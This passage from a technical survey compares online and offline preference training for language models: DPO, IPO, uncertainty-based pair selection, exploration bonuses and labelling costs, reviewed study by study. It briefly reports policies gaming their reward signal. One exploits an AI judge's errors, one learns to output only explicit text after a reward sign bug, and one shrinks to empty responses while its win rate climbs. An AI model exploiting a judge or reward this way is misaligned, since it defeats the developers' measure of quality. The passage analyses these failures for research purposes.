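Guo and colleagues compared training on online AI feedback with offline training on existing human labels. Human raters preferred online DPO in 59% to 64% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, and offline DPO in 4% to 20%, with the rest tied. On the summaries, online versions of IPO and SLiC won 65% and 71% of comparisons against their offline versions, and each lost less than 4%.

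These margins are large, but the two versions also had different oracles and different numbers of labels. On the summaries, offline DPO deteriorated sharply around step 3,500, and online DPO overtook it after step 4,000. At 128 pairs a step, the online run had used about 512,000 new labels by then. The public dataset of Reddit summaries has about 93,000 training pairs, so the offline run had probably been through it nearly five times when its results collapsed, and this repetition may have caused some of the decline.

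The choice of AI judge mattered even more. On the summaries, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with offline DPO when it used the largest judge, but only 47% and 36% with two smaller ones. Another language model, Gemini Pro, decided these comparisons. Human raters gave the policy trained with the smallest judge an average of 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO. Training on fresh responses labelled by a weak judge therefore worked about as well as training on old responses labelled by humans. On the helpfulness task, however, a larger policy trained with the smallest judge won 59% of comparisons with offline DPO.

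Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, designed an experiment without most of these differences:

1. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, standing in for human annotators, labels a public dataset.
2. The offline policy trains directly on those labelled pairs.
3. For the online policy, a smaller preference model trains on the same pairs and then labels the policy's new responses.

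Both policies have 770 million parameters and use the IPO loss. Both learn the oracle's preferences from the same labels, so the online policy has fresh responses but no fresh labels from the oracle. Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. As the divergence grew, the win rate of both policies first rose and then fell. The online policy reached a higher peak on all four datasets: Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Its advantage was largest on the first two. The researchers tried several training settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy, so tuning does not explain the difference.

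### Explanations for the online advantage

Online policies may do better because they train on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them to train an offline policy. On most datasets this brought little improvement, although on Chatbot Arena the offline policy came close to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm, which is encouraging for periodic collection because it suggests that the responses should come from a recent policy but not necessarily the latest one.

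Tang and colleagues also tested whether the responses in the offline dataset were not good enough. They had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the 11-billion-parameter model label them. An offline policy trained on these much better responses improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairing responses from an early and a late stage of the online run increased the contrast but did not help either. Datasets with at least one response from the starting model in each pair worked better, so closeness to the policy mattered more than quality or contrast.

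This seems to conflict with the results from ActiveUltraFeedback, where policies improved greatly when trained on responses from 30 other models. Those policies were about ten times as large, and some of the 30 models may have written similarly to them. Either could explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that trains the policy to imitate the preferred response in each pair. Online training kept its advantage over ordinary offline training on two of three datasets, but offline training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. As the policy grew to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly, while the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed much faster on two of three tasks. The evidence against coverage as the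 explanation is therefore strongest for small policies with a contrastive loss, and current language models are much larger.

The last explanation concerns how well each policy can tell good responses from bad ones. Using their implicit rewards, offline policies correctly predicted 60% to 70% of the preferences in the dataset. Online policies correctly predicted slightly under 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, prediction accuracy had little relation to win rate.

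The probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell during training in all versions, most sharply in the offline one. An offline policy can learn to classify pairs without becoming more likely to write the preferred responses, because training can lower the probability of the rejected ones further, as in the DPO example above. Online pairs contain only responses the policy is currently likely to write, so each update changes its output more directly.

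The result also raises a concern about acquisition functions that rank pairs by implicit reward. None of the policies predicted preferences between their own responses significantly better than chance, so the implicit reward gap between two newly generated responses may be a poor measure of how much they differ in quality.

### Self-generated and mixed data

More recent work supports using the policy's own responses. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on its own responses, then repeated the training with responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on the smaller model's responses brought gains of at most 1.7 points and often none, while training on the larger model's own responses did better in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the responses mattered more than their quality, although the smaller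 model's responses may also have been worse.

Developers can use the policy's own responses without having a judge label pairs throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise in which the current policy generates a batch of responses before DPO training starts or resumes, and the developer mixes the labelled pairs with existing data from other models. The order of the data may matter too. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), researchers seldom train on the policy's own responses first and other models' responses afterwards, because training would then end on data that do not match the policy.

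Offline training alone can also be good enough. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports results comparable to PPO without careful tuning, although its method does not address responses outside the dataset. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online learning often gives better results, but argues that offline methods are still worth developing. Tang and colleagues cite research that found no clear benefit from online training when the dataset already covered the highest-reward responses. This could explain the ties on the style tasks in OpenAI's experiment, since the starting model probably wrote plenty of cheerful or descriptive sentences.

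### Why human labelling usually stays periodic

Online AI feedback needs 128 labels before every gradient step. If each label took seven minutes, as it did when annotators compared long answers to hard questions, 2,000 steps would take nearly ten days, even with 128 annotators working in parallel day and night. The training hardware would be idle for most of that time. OpenAI's online system reduced the waiting by keeping at least 1,000 requests in the annotators' queue, but training still had to pause whenever the labels fell behind.

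Quality control is harder when labels go straight into training. The company that supplied OpenAI's labels tested its annotators with hidden check questions, whose answers trusted annotators had agreed on. The responses in these questions came from the starting model, so they became recognisable as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels.

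Online collection was also harder to engineer. Labelling, reward model training and policy training ran as a single system, so a bug in any part could stop all of it, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find the cause. One bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers suggested letting annotators stop a training run.

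Developers also discover mistakes in their instructions only after a policy has learned from the labels. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful requests, they asked annotators to choose the *more* harmful response. The labels showed the policy what to avoid but gave it few examples of thoughtful answers to such requests. Early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best response in later rounds. OpenAI's annotators had no instruction to penalise copying, and the researchers blame online collection for the fact that they didn't notice the copying sooner. A pause between rounds gives developers time to read the policy's responses and correct the instructions before they pay for more labels.

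For these reasons, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* recommends collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. It adds that this suits active learning, because the reward model learns by ordinary supervised training and the current policy can supply the pool. Anthropic's weekly rounds and the weekly deliveries in the labelling contract that Lambert describes follow much the same pattern. Even periodic collection is slow and expensive, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes.

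### AI judges and their errors

An AI judge removes most of the delay, but a policy can exploit a judge's errors just as it exploits a reward model's. In the earlier example, a judge that scores references highly might prefer the responses with invented sources, and every new batch of labels would then reinforce the fault. Length is a more familiar problem. Human raters and language models often favour longer responses, and online AI feedback produced significantly longer ones. When Guo and colleagues compared responses of similar length, online DPO still had the highest quality scores, so length does not explain all of its advantage.

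The judge's accuracy also depends on how the developer questions it. He et al. found that a language model agreed with human judgments more often when it scored responses than when it chose between two of them.

The best judges may also be too expensive to use throughout training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. Opus can use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning to assess a response. The researchers treat training directly on its scores as the upper limit on performance but consider it impractical. Instead, they also use Haiku as the reward model and give it Opus's written feedback on a limited number of responses. A developer using such an expensive judge again has to choose which responses it should assess.

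## Does selection still help when feedback is online?

In online training, the labels already cover responses from the current policy, which leaves less for an acquisition function to improve. Two studies from 2026 tested whether selection still helps, and their results appear to conflict. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined online training with uncertainty-based selection and needed less than a tenth of the labels that offline training did. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found that selection had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random.

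### Choosing two of sixteen responses

Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts from an internal Google collection, with one label per prompt. The oracle was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. It drew each label at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy. The experiment compared four ways of collecting labels:

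- **Offline:** the starting model writes every response.
- **Periodic:** a new policy takes over the writing after every 25,600 labels, and both the reward model and the policy then retrain from their initial weights on all the labels so far.
- **Online:** the reward model and policy update after every 64 labels. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the oracle compares two of them chosen at random.
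- **Information-directed:** the same as online, except that uncertainty determines which two responses the oracle compares.

The information-directed version chooses from the 120 pairs that sixteen responses form. Like infomax, it selects the pair whose predicted preference has the largest variance across its 100 reward heads. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one that learns from the labels and one with fixed random weights. The fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different where the labels provide little evidence. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

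One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so labelling it could teach the model little beyond a preference in wording. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers.

Before this choice, the heads had not learned from any labels, so their disagreement could only reflect how differently the pretrained network represented the two responses. At the start, then, the rule works mainly as a filter against near-duplicates. As labels arrive, the heads start to predict the same winner for some pairs, and the rule stops selecting those pairs even if the responses are very different.

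### How much of the gain comes from selection

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed policy matched the win rate that the offline policy reached with 200,000. Win rates were measured against the fine-tuned Gemma model from which training started, on 1,000 held-out prompts. This tenfold reduction in labels combines the gains from online feedback and from selection.

The fair test of selection is to compare the online version with the information-directed one. Asghari and colleagues plot a higher win rate for the information-directed version and conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains. They don't state how many labels selection saves by itself.

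That comparison isolates the effect of selection fairly well, because both versions generate 16 responses per prompt and use the same update rules. The main reward head has two hidden layers in the information-directed version and none in the other, but adding hidden layers did not improve the other versions. Selection can help the policy in two ways, because the labelled pairs train the reward model and also supply a quarter of the policy gradients.

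The offline and online versions differ in much more than the timing of the labels. For every 64 labels, the offline version computes 128 policy gradients, all from random pairs, while the online version computes 512. The offline version also lacks the affirmative nudge. The researchers developed each version separately by trial and error, so they presumably gave the offline one a fair chance, but the gap between the two curves reflects changes to the algorithm as well as fresher labels.

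Periodic collection can't separate these effects at 20,000 labels, because it is identical to offline training until its first new policy takes over after 25,600 labels.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their system would need one million labels to match an offline policy trained on one billion, a thousandfold gain. Nobody has run either experiment. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

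$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the policy would tie with the starting model, and $b$ controls how quickly its losses then shrink. Setting the two methods' win rates equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ information-directed ones is proportional to $n^{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the information-directed value of $b$ divided by the offline value.

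A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at one million imply that $\rho$ is about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at one million would be about 230-fold. A small error in the fitted curves therefore changes the projection a lot. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%. If the information-directed policy's win rate levelled off earlier, the gain would shrink.

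The tenfold result is a measurement, but it too depends on the simulator, which both labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. A method that learns the simulator's preferences faster will also learn its peculiarities faster, and both would raise the win rate. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its choices would be complex, as human choices are. They did not test the trained policies with people. They also say they did not intend to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results, and the prompts are internal, so another group would have to reconstruct much of the system to check the tenfold result.

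### Random pairs in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares active selection with random selection of pairs in online DPO, with no separate reward model. Its acquisition function resembles the hybrid version of APL, which filters prompts by entropy and then selects the pairs with the widest implicit reward gaps. The researchers call this uncertainty-based selection, but the second step favours pairs on which the policy is confident. The study therefore does not test least-confidence selection or committee disagreement.

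The researchers used LoRA to train four policies (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B) on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Each run took 625 steps with 64 pairs per step and used each pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labels. The oracles were three sizes of GPT-5 and three open reward models: DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety). The same oracle labelled the pairs and judged the trained policy against its starting model.

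With GPT-5 models as the oracle, random selection had the higher average win rate in all six comparisons:

| Task | Policy | Oracle | Random | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
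| General instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

On general instructions, active selection left the policy about as good as its starting model. The open reward models gave more mixed results. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and oracle, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs in each setting.

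The researchers suggest that the policy's own responses are already an informative pool and that a well-pretrained model needs little steering. They did not test this explanation. The selection score may also be at fault. If implicit rewards were as poor a guide to the policy's own responses as in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, selecting pairs with wide reward gaps would achieve little, and filtering prompts by entropy would only make the training set less representative.

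Random selection did sometimes fail badly. The researchers also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks to check for lost general ability. When they trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with Beaver as the oracle and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection it hardly changed. The standard deviation across the three Beaver runs was 15.9 points, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two almost nothing.

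Win rates can hide such a collapse. In one example with Gemma 2B and Beaver, the policy's responses shrank from about 200 characters to empty strings while its win rate rose above 70%, perhaps because an empty response is harmless.

Active selection did not reliably prevent these failures. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six settings with random selection and in three with active selection. In one of those three, Llama 3.2 3B on general instructions with DeBERTa, the policies trained on random pairs had no such drop. Three runs per setting are too few to show that active selection makes a collapse less likely.

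It also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of generating, selecting and training took 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

### What could explain the different results

The two studies differ in nearly every part of the design:

| | Asghari and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy update | Policy gradient | DPO |
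| Separate reward model | Yes, updated with every batch | No |
| Selection score | Disagreement among 100 heads | Policy entropy, then implicit reward gap |
| Labels | Up to 200,000 | About 10,000 |
| Baseline for the main result | Offline training | Online training with random pairs |

The results seem to conflict partly because the studies use different baselines. Random pairs did well in *Random Is Hard to Beat* when the policy trained online, and in experiments at Google DeepMind, online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training. The results still differ on how much selection adds to online training.

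The reward model is a plausible reason for this. Asghari and colleagues found that online training worked much less well without one, but they did not test whether selection still helps in that case. DPO trains the policy directly on the selected pairs, which may be why infomax chose worse pairs for DPO than random selection did in ActiveUltraFeedback.

Neither study tried the other's selection score, but Singhal and colleagues used committee disagreement in an online DPO method called AERO. AERO sends a prompt to the oracle only when the committee's votes for the best response are widely split. Otherwise, it uses the committee's label. For pairs sent to the oracle, a randomly drawn committee member picks the first response. The second is the response whose reward gap from the first varies most across the committee. AERO also discards pairs that the members individually score as close to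 a tie, since labels for those pairs would mostly add noise.

To test routing by disagreement, Singhal and colleagues compared it with a control that sent the same average share of prompts to the oracle at random. Over three runs with Llama 3.2 1B, routing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label count the two versions shared. Selection can therefore help in online DPO, but the experiment does not show that the choice of response pair matters, because the two versions chose pairs in the same way and differed only in which prompts went to the oracle.

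The full method also beat ordinary online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with about half as many oracle labels. Qwen2.5 1.5B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3% with 31,500 labels, compared with 12.9% with 64,000 for online DPO. For Llama 3 8B, the win rates were 44.4% with 18,300 labels and 40.5% with 38,400, from a single run of each method. Part of this saving comes from the committee labelling some pairs without the oracle. The oracle was a fixed reward model without random noise.

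These results make the number of labels an unlikely explanation. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen policy trained with AERO reached 13.6% with 6,800 labels, while online DPO reached 11.5% with 12,800, so 10,000 labels can be enough to show a difference. The selection score and the separate reward model remain the most likely causes. AERO uses both a committee score and a reward model, so we can't isolate the effect of either from its results. An experiment could separate the effects by testing both selection scores with and without a reward model that trains the policy, but none of these studies did.

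### Steering what the policy writes

An acquisition function can only select responses that the policy has already generated. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a million, it will almost never enter the pool. An *exploration bonus* changes the training objective so that the policy generates less familiar responses. The oracle can then label every pair, without any selection.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that ordinary online DPO can fail without such a bonus. Their example has only two possible responses, and the starting model hardly ever writes the better one. With some fixed probability, the policy stays well short of the best policy for at least $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one label each, which is about 260 rounds when $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 when $\beta=0.01$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further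 from the starting model, which makes rare responses more valuable but no easier to find.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_i\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\,i)\Big\}.$$

Each labelled pair contains one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde y_i$, from the starting model. The added term lowers the probability of the starting model's responses, which shifts probability to other responses. The DPO term counteracts this where labels show that the starting model's responses are better. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

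Xie and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{C/T}$ after $T$ labels, under several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The network can represent the best policy.
- No policy it can represent makes a response more than a fixed factor more or less probable than the starting model does.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the objective, although the bonus makes the objective non-convex and finding that minimum may be hard.

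The constant $C$ measures how well a single distribution could cover the responses of every possible policy. The guarantee is useful only if $C$ is moderate, and nobody knows its value for a real language model. The bound also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and this factor is about 400 when $R=3$. In a preliminary evaluation, XPO matched other forms of DPO with significantly fewer labels.

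In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) argue that a bonus can direct the policy to uncertain responses without producing the comparisons that would reduce the uncertainty. In one example, response A is better than B and C, which are equally good. VPO, a method related to XPO, gives B and C a bonus because their gaps from A are uncertain. But it draws both responses in a pair from the current policy, so it keeps comparing B with C and learns nothing about A. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks.

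XPO avoids this problem by always including a response from the starting model, but that response may be too weak. If it is nearly always terrible, the current policy's response wins every time, and the labels don't show whether that response is merely good or the best one. The proven lower bound on the loss in this second example is small, at 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

Li and Yan propose comparing responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one, so that the opponent improves during training. Their bound on the total shortfall grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$ when $\beta$ is small, and it avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. However, the bound covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and it grows with at least the square of the length of that list. A language model can write so many different responses that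 the bound is too large to be useful for estimating how many labels the model would need.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, find a different fault in the theory behind earlier bonuses. In that theory, the bonus favours reward models that would let a policy earn high reward while staying close to the starting model. Li, Oh and Li prove that with the usual KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the final policy, and that with some other penalties it favours responses the starting model already writes often. The working versions of XPO and VPO avoid this problem because they use approximations.

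The general exploratory bonus must encourage responses more strongly when the starting model rarely writes them. A condition on the bonus's derivatives guarantees this, but it does not limit the number of labels needed.

The gains on ordinary prompts were small. After three rounds with Mistral 7B and a reward model as the oracle, models trained with three versions of the new bonus won 79.7% to 81.0% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 79.7% for XPO and 78.4% for repeated DPO without a bonus. With Llama 3 8B, the new versions won 74.3% to 75.0%, compared with 73.1% for repeated DPO and 72.4% for XPO.

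A bonus should matter most when the starting model seldom writes good responses. To test this, Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems, removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5 7B could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest. They used a program that checked the answers in place of a preference oracle. Given 16 attempts at each problem in three test sets, the model solved an average of 62% to 63% when trained with a bonus and 57% when trained without one. The result supports the argument for exploration, but it comes from problems whose answers a program can check, which don't need preference labels.

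In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, committee disagreement did better than one such bonus, adapted from COPO, which rewards the policy for responses unlike those it has written before. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the adapted COPO reached 12.5% on AlpacaEval 2 after 64,000 labels, about the same as online DPO without a bonus. COPO's designers did not intend it for this setting, so the adaptation may have put it at a disadvantage.

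### When selection pays for itself

Selection saves money if the labels it avoids cost more than the extra computation:

$$(N_{\text{random}}-N_{\text{selected}})\times\text{price per label}\;>\;\text{cost of extra generation and scoring}.$$

The timings in *Random Is Hard to Beat* allow an estimate of the right-hand side. Suppose an H200 costs $3 an hour and each cycle supplies 64 labels. Collecting and training on 10,000 selected labels then takes about 7.9 hours and costs $23.60 in computation. With 15,000 random labels, the same work takes about 35 minutes and costs $1.70. If 10,000 selected labels are as good as 15,000 random ones, roughly the saving in APL's original film review experiment, selection avoids 5,000 labels and adds $22 of computation.

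| Oracle | Price per label | Saved on labels | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, short comments | 0.1 cents | $5 | −$17 |
| Human, short comments | 8.3 cents | $415 | $393 |
| AI judge, 32,000 tokens of reasoning | 32 cents | $1,600 | $1,578 |
| Human, seven-minute comparison | $2.33 | $11,650 | $11,628 |

The first two prices are those quoted earlier for labelling TikTok comments. The other two are hypothetical and assume that the AI judge costs 10 dollars per million tokens and the annotator costs 20 dollars an hour.

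With the cheapest oracle, selection would have to cut the number of labels to about a third to break even. With a seven-minute human comparison, avoiding 1% of the labels would cover the cost of the computation. An AI judge that reasons at length can cost more than a person making a quick choice, so the price per label matters more than whether the oracle is human. But if selection avoids no labels, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* generally found, the developer loses about $22 for every 10,000 labels, whatever the price per label, and possibly some quality.

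The twentyfold overhead is specific to one rule and one implementation. In the system built by Asghari and colleagues, the version that picks pairs at random also generates 16 responses per prompt, because the policy update needs them. Selection adds only the training and scoring of 100 small heads. If that hypothetically cost 0.01 cents per selected label, selection would pay for itself even with the cheapest oracle once it avoided one label for every ten it selected. A developer whose current method generates only two responses per prompt would also have to pay to generate the other 14.
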